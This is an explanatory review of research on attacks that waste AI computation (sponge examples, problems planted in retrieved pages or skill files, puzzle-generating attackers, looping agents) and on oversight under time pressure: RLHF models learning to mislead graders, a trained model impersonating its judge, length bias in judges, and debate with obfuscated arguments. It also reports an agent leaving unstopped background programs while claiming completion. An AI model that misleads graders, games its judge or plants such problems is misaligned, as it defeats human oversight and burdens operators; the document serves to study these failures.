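Crosby and Wallach tested the programming language Perl with about 90,000 short strings chosen to collide in version 5.6.1's hash table. That version took 6,506 seconds to store them, while version 5.8.0, which had a different hash function, took under two seconds. Finding colliding strings for both versions took about an hour of computing, which an attacker would need to do only once. The victim's work grows with the square of the number of strings, so doubling them would roughly quadruple the delay.

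One remedy is for a program to pick its hash function at random from a suitable family each time it starts, so that nobody can predict which items will collide. Another is to limit the search, as one internet address server did by giving up after checking 100 items in a bucket and treating the item it was looking for as missing. This does little harm, since the server can look the address up again.

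### Sponge examples

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) applied the same principle to neural networks. A sponge example is an input that makes a network use as much energy or time as possible. The researchers wrote that, to their knowledge, this was the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning parts of a system.

Language models are good targets because the computation they need depends on the number of *tokens*, the words or word fragments they read and write. Shumailov and colleagues describe a 16-letter word that takes four tokens when spelled correctly and seven with one typo. A model also writes its output one token at a time, so an input that leads to a long output takes even more computation.

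The researchers searched for sponge examples using either the network's internal parameters or a genetic algorithm that needed only measurements of energy use or response time. The algorithm bred each new pool of inputs from the tenth of the previous pool that had used the most energy or taken the longest to process.

Sponge examples, which are inputs found by searching for ones that waste energy, often raised the energy use and delay of language models by a factor of about 30, although they were no longer than normal inputs. In one language test, random characters took 13.5 times as much energy as natural text of the same length and sponge examples took 26.6 times as much, so the search only about doubled the effect of random characters. Image models used just 1–3% more energy on sponge examples, because they do nearly the same calculations for every picture of a given size.

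Shumailov and colleagues also tested Microsoft Azure's live translation service with inputs of 50 characters. The genetic algorithm increased the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. This 6,000-fold increase is so large partly because the initial response time was so short, but six seconds is still a long time to translate 50 characters. It suggests that the service had no tight limit on the work it would do for one request.

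### Reasoning models and planted problems

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the number of steps varies with the input. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even without an attacker, these models may produce long, repetitive reasoning for a problem as simple as 2 + 3.

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, studied applications that consult web pages or files to answer a user's question. An attacker who controls one of these sources adds an unrelated problem that takes many steps to solve. The model works through it and then answers the user's question as usual. The researchers tested nine models on short factual questions (the FreshQA and SQuAD datasets) and on stories that require several steps of inference (MuSR). These are some of the results:

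| Model and test | Reasoning tokens, normal | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Accuracy, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 (46×) | 100% → 100% |
| o1, FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 (13×) | 91% → 95% |
| o4-mini, object placement (MuSR) | 290 | 3,530 (12×) | 54% → 46% |
| GPT-5, FreshQA | 560 | 3,610 (6×) | 84% → 80% |
| Claude 3.7, murder mysteries (MuSR) | 670 | 1,810 (3×) | 80% → 66% |

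The slowdown factor depends heavily on how easy the original question was. Under attack, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 tokens in all five tests, yet the factor ranged from 6 to 46. The planted problem seems to add a roughly fixed number of tokens, so the factor is highest for questions that normally need few.

The answers mostly stayed correct. Accuracy fell in 30 of the 45 combinations of model and test, rose in nine and stayed the same in six, with an average loss of about two percentage points. Accuracy on the murder mysteries fell more, by between five and six points. Each MuSR test had only about 50 questions, so many of the changes could be due to chance.

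The operator of the application pays for the extra tokens. At $10 per million output tokens, the price the researchers give for GPT-5, the cost of the reasoning for a FreshQA question rose from about 0.6 cents to 3.6 cents. That would add about $30,000 to the cost of a million questions. Users with free access or a flat subscription pay nothing extra and may notice only a delay.

Coding agents also wasted computation when the planted problem was in a "skill" file, which tells an agent how to do a particular kind of task. Reasoning tokens rose from 225 to 622 in Claude Code and from 722 to 9,175 in OpenCode, an open-source agent. Claude Code's other output rose more than its reasoning did, from 2,495 tokens to 10,545. Agents wrote extra files to work on the planted problems. All the programs they produced still passed their tests.

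Newer models do not seem to resist the attack better. On FreshQA, o3-mini and GPT-5 both normally used about 560 reasoning tokens, but under attack o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used 3,610. Among Claude models, reasoning token use under attack rose from 1,710 for Claude 3.7 to 3,900 for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

### Attackers that learn to waste computation

*Inducing Overthink* (2026) describes a genetic algorithm that alters the logic of problems until reasoning models think about them at length. Inputs evolved on a small open model also worked against large commercial ones.

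In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write short puzzles. The reward rose with the predicted length of another model's reasoning. Across ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, responses to the puzzles averaged 18,759 tokens, compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions and 11,926 for problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition.

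Training improved the attacker less than these figures suggest. The same model's puzzles already took 12,201 tokens before training, which added about 54%. Some honest questions also took nearly as many tokens as the attack. On DeepSeek-R1, AIME problems averaged 18,136 tokens, compared with 21,538 for the trained attacker's puzzles.

Liu and colleagues then simulated a server that handles one request at a time. In each run, attack puzzles replaced a tenth of the legitimate requests, and the server capped every response at a fixed number of tokens.

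| Maximum response, tokens | Honest requests per minute, no attack | Honest requests per minute, 10% attack | Attack's share of computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.65 | 6.90 | 27.4% |
| 8,000 | 8.69 | 5.73 | 43.0% |
| 16,000 | 7.89 | 4.36 | 57.2% |
| 32,000 | 8.52 | 4.28 | 64.3% |

At the highest limit, the attack requests made up a tenth of the total but took almost two thirds of the computing time and halved the honest traffic. A small part of that loss arose because the attack requests replaced a tenth of the honest ones in every attacked run. Commercial servers usually process many requests together, so the loss on a real service could be quite different.

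### Cost for others, with no verdict to win

These attackers do not get a favourable decision from the models they slow down. Someone who plants a problem in a web page never sees the answer, and someone who submits a puzzle gets a long solution that is probably useless to them. They can gain only from the harm to others, for example if they want a competitor to pay more or its customers to wait.

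AI agents can also waste computation without anyone gaining from it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an incident in which a person was prompting two AI agents every few messages, but their owner thought they were stuck in an endless conversation and shut one down. The researchers then tried to create a real loop. An agent told to keep checking its files until nothing changed stopped after about three minutes. But when they told two agents to reply whenever the other posted a message, the conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. By then the agents were designing a protocol for working together.

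That is only about as many tokens as three responses to Liu and colleagues' puzzles, so the conversation itself used little computation. The background programs the agents started may have been a bigger problem. In another attempt, an agent set up two programs to monitor a file, gave neither a stopping condition, and reported that the task was complete.

A loop can also stop agents from completing their task. In an attack described in *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), two malicious websites cause a pair of agents to hand a task back and forth until they reach their step limit. The run then crashes, and the user gets no result.

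### When the slow model is a judge

An attacker may win by slowing a judge model that has a time limit. OverThink mostly left answers correct, so a judge with enough time might still reject bad work. If the time limit passes before the judge finishes, the default outcome applies.

Crosby and Wallach demonstrated an early parallel on Bro, a program that watches network traffic for signs of attack. They sent it data chosen to collide in its hash table, more slowly than a dial-up modem could have. Bro fell so far behind that the operating system discarded 71% of the packets waiting for inspection. Bro only observes traffic, so packets it misses can still reach their destination. Crosby and Wallach point out that overloading Bro first would be an excellent way to hide a second attack.

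Whether a slowdown causes a missed deadline depends on the rest of the system. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of such attacks, give a simple formula. If one stage normally takes a share *f* of the total time, and an attack makes that stage *A* times slower, the whole process takes

1 + *f*(*A* − 1)

times as long. Consider a judge that normally needs 10 seconds, 8 of them for reasoning, and has a limit of 60. Here *f* is 0.8, and the judge misses the deadline once *A* exceeds 7.25. If time rises in proportion to tokens, the 13-fold increase for o1 on FreshQA would be enough, while the sixfold increase for GPT-5 would not.

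If a judge misses its deadline, the attacker's work is accepted only if late work passes by default, as with any other evaluator. But a system may instead send late cases to a faster, less accurate judge, and an attacker might then slow the first judge to reach the second. How often this would work is unknown, because the experiments on reasoning models measured tokens and answers rather than late verdicts.

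### What the defences cost

A token cap stops a model after a fixed number of tokens. Gu and colleagues conclude that only limits enforced while the model is running can guarantee that computation stays below a maximum. Asking models to reason concisely shortened their responses by about 48% on non-mathematical tasks, with little loss of accuracy, but a model can exceed the requested length. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes tampering with several models so that a trigger made them reason indefinitely. Every triggered test ran until the token limit stopped it.

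Low caps appear to do almost no harm to honest users in Liu and colleagues' simulation because all the honest requests were simple factual questions. An 8,000-token cap would probably cut off DeepSeek-R1 on most AIME problems, which took it more than twice that many tokens on average. The cap would probably affect few of the same problems on GPT-5, which averaged 2,222 tokens on them. Liu and colleagues note that providers often allow 16,000 to 32,000 tokens to avoid truncating honest work, and their attack did the most damage at those settings.

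Early stopping tries to end a computation when continuing is unlikely to help. Gu and colleagues describe a method for reasoning models with a statistical guarantee that holds only under stated assumptions, and they did not test it against attackers who adapt to it. Better measurements exist for older language models that can answer from an early layer of the network when they are confident. One attack pushed the average stopping point to layer 11.49. Extra training brought it back to between 6.1 and 6.4, about where it had been before the attack, but lowered accuracy on normal inputs by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points.

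Filtering removes irrelevant material before the reasoning model reads it. Kumar, Roh and colleagues had GPT-4o filter MuSR stories containing planted problems. When the attacker had woven the problem into the story, filtering cut reasoning to 450 tokens, slightly below the normal 540, but accuracy was 30%, compared with 60% for unattacked, unfiltered stories. With a generic planted problem, the model used 3,030 reasoning tokens after filtering and got no answers right. Rewording the stories instead gave higher accuracy, at 40% with 820 tokens for the woven-in problem and 50% with 250 tokens for the generic one. These percentages are rough, since accuracy under the undefended generic attack was 100%, higher than with no attack.

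Kumar, Roh and colleagues also suggest setting the reasoning budget from the user's question alone, before the model reads any outside material. A problem planted in that material then couldn't raise the budget. An attacker could still raise it by submitting a hard puzzle directly, as could an honest user with a hard question.

Operators can also limit how much work they accept from users they do not know. Gu and colleagues tested this on a system in which small devices send difficult inputs to a larger server. During a flood of requests from many false identities, a shared limit on unregistered users cut the delay for the slowest 1% of honest requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the server refused 52.1% of honest unregistered requests, up from 2.8%. The devices had to handle those inputs themselves, and overall accuracy on honest inputs fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

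Limits on single requests do little to prevent long conversations between agents, because every message can be short. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay below the limit at each stage and still overload the whole system. The agents that talked for nine days needed a limit on the entire conversation, and their background programs needed a set stopping time.

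## Language models trained by human graders who are short of time

People also grade language models' answers under time pressure, and developers use the grades to train the models. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a sample of a model's answers or choose the better of two. Having people grade every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the human grades. They then train the language model, over many rounds, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

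### How a deadline changes what training rewards

Suppose graders have three minutes to check each answer and approve it if they find no mistake in that time. A wrong answer scores zero if its mistake takes two minutes to find, but scores as high as a correct answer if the mistake takes four. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so it favours mistakes that take more than three minutes to find, even though nobody asked for them.

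Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct and *h* the share of wrong answers that survive the three minutes. If graders approve every correct answer, the share of all answers they approve is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*.

One more percentage point of accuracy raises approval by 1 − *h* points, while one more point of *h* raises it by 1 − *a*. Hiding mistakes therefore raises approval more per point than avoiding them when *h* is greater than *a*. For a model that is right half the time, this happens when graders miss more than half of its mistakes. If they miss 70%, an extra point of accuracy adds only 0.3 points of approval. The formula leaves out how hard each improvement is to learn, which may matter more.

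### The 2024 experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF has this effect on real people. Its reading task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The graders were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

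In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Graders in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts, and Wen and colleagues had dropped candidates who did badly in a trial round. The models were versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder with 7 billion parameters, which was small for the time.

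These graders only measured the results and did not supply the rewards used in training. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried a "general" reward model, based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They also tried a "task-specific" one, based on verdicts from people who had judged QuALITY arguments without a time limit.

The programming reward imitated the quick checks that graders make. In a pilot study, graders had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of the about 34 tests that APPS has per problem. The correlation between this reward and the graders' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one grader and another.

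| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Graders' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed. The rate at which graders accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, though the paper's abstract gives these figures as percentages. In relative terms, graders accepted about 60% more wrong answers than before in both cases.

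Graders of the reading task chose between two answers, so random guessing would have given an error rate of 50%. They did only a little better than that before the model was trained, and worse after it was trained with the task-specific reward. Error rates rose for 71% of these graders with the task-specific reward, for 76% with the general one, and for nine of the ten programmers.

### Programs that passed their graders' tests

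After training, the model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated loops and branches. Graders struggled to follow the code and relied on tests instead. These programs could pass all three to five tests that a grader wrote, while the original model's incorrect programs typically failed the first. The trained model also wrote fewer of the risky lines that graders look for first, such as lines that may read past the end of a list.

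Wen and colleagues show two incorrect programs for the same problem. The original model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, but a grader could see from its clear structure that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%. The person grading it could not follow its logic and wrote three tests, all of which the program passed. If the grader had drawn those tests at random from a large set like the benchmark's, a program with that pass rate would have passed all three about 3.5% of the time (0.326<sup>3</sup>).

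The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it may be more striking than most, but it still shows why the check failed. People who have to invent tests in a few minutes tend to choose simple cases, the kind the reward had trained the model on.

### Exhausted attention or persuasion

The graders did not have time to read a 5,000-token passage in full. It has roughly 3,750 words, which take about 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. In three minutes a grader could read about a fifth of it. But graders used the full three minutes for both the original and the trained model, so running out of time cannot by itself explain why they accepted more wrong answers after training.

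After the model was trained, graders marked more wrong answers as right with 100% confidence, which suggests that its arguments did more than use up their time. Graders could say they were unsure, and Wen and colleagues counted that as a rejection, so arguments that only used up time should have left more graders unsure and lowered approval.

The extra mistakes on the programs were mainly in verdicts given at 75% confidence, and the payment scheme may have contributed. An "unsure" verdict paid $2, while a verdict at 75% confidence paid $4 if right and $2 if wrong, so a programmer who ran out of time had no financial reason to answer "unsure".

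The reading results therefore seem to come mostly from persuasion. The trained model invented more believable evidence and argued consistently for one answer, while the original model sometimes switched from one to the other partway through. In an argument about open-access journals, the trained model made up statistics that the grader then cited as a reason for agreeing.

Lack of time still helped the persuasion work. A grader who had read the whole passage could have noticed that a quotation wasn't in it. Careful readers can answer these questions, since the dataset's correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

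The programs come closer to exhausting the graders' resources, because code that is hard to read takes more work to check. The extra work was small, though. Graders spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the original model's, out of a possible 600, and wrote slightly more tests. More time would have helped if graders had used it to think of harder tests or work through the code, but another ten simple tests would probably have passed as well.

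Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for true correctness, so a program earned a reward only if it passed every test. Accuracy then rose, and the share of wrong answers that graders accepted rose much less than under the faulty rewards. On the reading task, the models' arguments were often unconvincing, and graders tended to choose "unsure". This suggests that the faulty rewards, rather than the training method, caused most of the misleading behaviour.

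### Critics of the reward setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) have since seriously criticized the reading result in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They set out to build on the experiment and found that its code cut the stories to a small fraction of their length before the language model received them. A version of the critique on the ICLR conference's blog, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the shortened stories to contain too little information to answer the questions. When the critics repeated the training, each of their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

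The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It could only guess whether an answer was correct, based on how the argument sounded. Since the language model usually couldn't work out the answer either, training could improve little except how persuasively it wrote.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

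They also tested the new model with the story withheld again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall, so the model was no longer exploiting the reward by their definition, which requires the reward to rise and accuracy to fall. This is weaker evidence against Wen and colleagues than it sounds, because a rising reward with flat accuracy is much the same pattern as the original paper found, where approval rose and accuracy stayed flat. The test does show that the missing text prevented most of the genuine improvement.

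In a reply printed with the critique, the original authors say that leaving out the story simulates hurried graders, who lack the time to check a long article. They add that training software commonly shortens inputs. They still call the behaviour unintended, but accept that others may define "unintended" differently. The critics object that the paper mentions neither the missing story nor the shortened inputs.

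Withholding the story from the reward model is too extreme a simulation of a time limit. A person with three minutes can at least look for a quotation or read the paragraph that the question is about, while a reward model without the story can't check answers against it at all. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how much RLHF would mislead people if the reward came from graders who made quick checks. This limitation matters because other work has relied on the experiment, including *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which presents the result as a real-world demonstration of its own theory.

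The programming result has held up better. The study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the study with human graders on either task. They accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

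### Whether more time would have helped

Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so the evidence on this question is indirect. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time were better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and position of sources. Even with enough time, however, people who could consult a language model throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those who had no model.

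People also tend to judge answers less favourably when they reconsider them. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) asked eight people to rate answers from language models and then rate them again about 44 hours later. When they changed their ratings for accuracy or trust, they mostly lowered them. Some had tried the advice or run the code in the meantime, so they had new evidence as well as more time.

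A judge model allows a more direct test, because researchers can set how much it writes before it decides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. Its reward came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read each solution and judged whether the final answer was right. This judge was given the whole problem, unlike the reward model in the 2024 reading task.

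The reward kept rising during training, but accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable. When the researchers limited how much the judge could reason, by turning off its hidden reasoning and holding its written assessment to fewer than fifty words, the trained model learned to exploit it faster. A judge that cannot reason at length is also worse at mathematics, so the experiment doesn't fully separate time from ability, though the two may be much the same thing for a model that works by writing out its reasoning.

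Over the course of training, the standard judge's average written assessment shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge never changed. The trained model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, write in an authoritative tone and declare problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained impersonation. This was fairly pure persuasion, since the judge stopped checking before using up its large budget.

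### Graders that prefer longer answers

A longer answer leaves a grader less time for checking, and it can look more thorough. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses concise and padded versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 477 words. A grader who reads 240 words a minute and has three minutes would have about 2 minutes 17 seconds left to check the concise version, but only about one minute to check the padded one.

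People tend to favour longer answers. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that in Chatbot Arena's votes, the length of an answer has a regression coefficient of 0.2381, compared with 0.0290 for headings. An increase of one unit on the site's normalised length scale therefore multiplies an answer's odds of winning by about 1.27, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 56%. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since longer answers can contain more useful information. But the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also rewarded dense answers with many references even when the references were of doubtful quality.

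Judge models often prefer longer answers more strongly than people do. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares models that hold spoken conversations, measured a length bias of 12.9% in human judges and 17.3% in model judges. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, but two small models favoured them by about 2 points less. When people called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

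In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tried to isolate the effect of length by expanding answers to about 2.8 times their original size in a way that should have left the two versions tied. The length score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. A similar score measures the judge's preference for markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, over plain prose with the same content.

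| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for formatted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The length test had only 50 pairs, so Claude Sonnet 4's preference for shorter answers is a net difference of six pairs and could be chance. The large positive scores are less likely to be chance. Formatting affected most of these judges at least as strongly as length did, and it adds no reading time for a grader, which suggests that appearance explains a good part of what judges reward.

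Reward models can learn such preferences from patterns in human choices. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that the reward models and judges they tested preferred padded answers 60.1% of the time. Across five features (padding, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the average correlation was −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. Retraining on pairs that marked the padded or otherwise inflated answer as worse reduced average disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%.

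### Correcting for length

A leaderboard can also correct for length after the judging. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often a judge model prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that entrants could change their results greatly just by asking a model to be brief or detailed. They then fitted a formula in which the chance of winning is

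logistic(*M* + *L* + *I*),

where logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>). *M* stands for the quality of the model, *L* for the difference in length and *I* for how the model does on the particular instruction. The corrected result sets *L* to zero, which estimates how often the model would have won with answers as long as the baseline's. If *M* + *I* is −0.4 and *L* is 0.6, for example, the model wins 55% of the time before the correction and 40% after it.

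| Win rate when asked for brief → detailed answers | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |

The correction worked very well for Mixtral but left Claude 2.1 with a gap of 12 points, down from 15. Across all models, it raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. It could also have let entrants game the ranking in a new way, by cutting their worst answers short so that the formula would attribute the failures to length. Dubois and colleagues prevented this by making the formula attribute poor results to the model first, and to length only when the model didn't fully explain them.

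Some developers have since overcorrected. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on the mathematics answers and measured how often each preferred a correct answer to a wrong one. An older model did better when the correct answer was padded, but several newer ones did worse and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a padded correct one. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. An agent that padded its answers would probably lose points with the newer models.

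Correcting a preference for length does not give the grader more time to check a long answer. Whether long answers are harder for models to judge depends on the material. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four recent judges on six datasets. On three of them, accuracy generally fell as texts got longer. On the others it showed no steady decline, and some judges did better on the longer texts of one dataset.

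A model can still learn to exploit a preference for length if nothing limits how much it writes. In another part of their experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to argue against each solution in front of the judge. In early runs its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was wrong. Penalizing critiques that exceeded a limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this. The limit also left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes, even when a fuller explanation might have helped the judge.

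## Debates in which a false argument is too large to check

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic argued against each solution in front of a judge, which is a simple form of debate. In AI safety, *debate* means that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides who is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. The debaters take turns making short statements up to a limit, and training rewards the winner.

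### How a debate saves the judge work

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large pull request. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge now only has to find out which version is in use, without reading the pull request.

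If each round halves the part in dispute, ten rounds reduce a 1,000-step argument to one step. This works only if the honest debater can tell in every round which half contains the mistake.

Irving and colleagues compared debate with results from complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems need. A judge working alone can settle questions whose answers have a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would take an extremely long time. But perfect debaters may need unlimited computing power.

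"AI Safety via Debate" describes a first experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it. Six pixels leave little room to hide a flaw in an argument, so the experiment did not show how well debate works when arguments are long.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

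*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems, with judges who knew less physics than the debaters. The first judges, hired online, were often inattentive, so later judges had to answer five reasoning questions correctly. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would be hard for them.

Dishonest debaters evaded questions and changed what they meant by ambiguous words. The researchers changed the rules to stop this, such as by letting a debater question an opponent's teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, which made it harder for the opponent to change a definition later. But they found no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*. These are large arguments for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which ones. The honest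 debater knows that the conclusion is false but cannot show the judge why.

Barnes and Christiano show how to construct such an argument in formal logic. To defend a false claim *F*, a debater picks a statement *A* that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false. If *A* is true, the conditional is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the conditional counts as true, because logicians treat a conditional as true when its condition is false.

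The debater can defend each of the two statements in the same way, with a new statement that has an even chance of being true. That makes four statements, one of them false, and ten doublings make 1,024. The debater doesn't know which one is false either.

In a real debate, the dishonest debater picks subclaims that would probably be true if the conclusion were true, and would have about an even chance of being true if it were false. The subclaims also have to sound like something an honest expert would say.

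Obfuscation takes little work because the debaters write out only the branch they follow. In ten rounds the dishonest debater writes 20 statements, but the opponent may have to search 1,024 to find the false one. Each further round adds two statements and doubles the search, so the ratio between the two sides' work grows much as it does in the XML file with its 32 doublings.

Factoring large numbers provides another example. A computer can quickly show that a number is not prime, but nobody has published a comparably fast way for ordinary computers to find its factors. A dishonest debater can therefore take a large number that is not prime, pick a threshold *X*, and claim that the number has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false but would have to find a factor to say which. Barnes and Christiano doubt this would fool a judge, because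 the honest debater could explain why finding factors is so much harder than testing whether a number is prime.

The physics arguments were harder to dismiss because honest arguments about the same problems were also long. Two of the honest arguments had reached about 30 statements each with less than half of the argument written out. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater, and the researchers thought this was probably too much to expect.

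A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument was suspicious. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, which makes it hard to justify to a judge step by step.

Barnes and Christiano published examples of obfuscated arguments, which show that people can build such arguments. They reported no success rate, and nobody had systematically checked whether experts new to the arguments could find the flaws.

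### One false step among 1,000

Consider an argument with 1,000 steps, all of which must be true, and a judge who has time to check 10. One step is false. If the honest debater can point to it, the judge needs to check only that step. Otherwise the judge can only pick 10 steps at random, which gives a 1% chance of finding the false one. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have a 50% chance.

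Random checks work much better when an argument can fail only if many of its steps are false. If 100 of the 1,000 steps were false, ten checks would find at least one of them about 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters cannot find the flaws, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check this way or would still hold despite a few mistakes.

If half of all such arguments are entirely correct and the other half contain one false step, checking ten steps and finding no error raises the probability that the argument is correct from 50% to only about 50.3%.

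The verdict then depends on how the judge treats arguments that can't be fully checked. If the judge accepts any argument in which nobody has found a mistake, the false argument passes 99% of the time. If the judge rejects every argument that is too large to check, the false argument never passes, but neither does a correct argument of the same size, so an honest debater may lose without having made a mistake.

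In this case, the judge lacks the time to check enough steps, and the honest debater lacks the computing power to find the flaw. Doubling the judge's time would raise the chance of finding the false step to only 2%. An honest debater who could check all 1,000 steps would solve the problem, but only if every step had been written down.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, studied debates in which the first debater does write out every step. The second debater reads them all and points to one step as mistaken, and the judge checks only that step. In the 1,000-step case, an honest second debater would check every step and find the mistake, so the chance of catching it would rise from 1% to 100%.

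"Doubly efficient" means that the protocol limits both the honest debater's work and the judge's. The bounds depend on *T*, the number of steps in the computation being debated, and on *l*, the length of one question to a person. The table omits constant factors.

| Version | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human answers, computation uses memory *S* | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | a fixed number |
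| Fixed human answers, with cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | a fixed number |
| Variable human answers, with cross-examination | *K*<sup>2</sup>*T* log *T* | *K*<sup>2</sup> + *l* log *T* | *K*<sup>2</sup> |

Cross-examination here means questioning separate copies of a debater that have not seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder to keep a lie consistent. In the second version, going from 1,000 steps to a million multiplies the honest debater's work by about 2,000, but it only doubles the judge's work and doesn't change the number of questions put to people. These guarantees hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

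The last version allows for people who disagree with each other or change their minds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on caffeine and learning. The first debater excludes a study and estimates that 75% of people would agree that it has a clear methodological flaw. If the second debater objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and the first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. This version accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

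It also assumes a limit, *K*, on how much small changes in human judgement can affect the result. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result must change by less than *K* points. The judge's work grows with *K*<sup>2</sup>, so the method saves work only if *K* is much smaller than the square root of *T*. If *T* were a million steps and *K* were 1,000, the method would save the judge no work.

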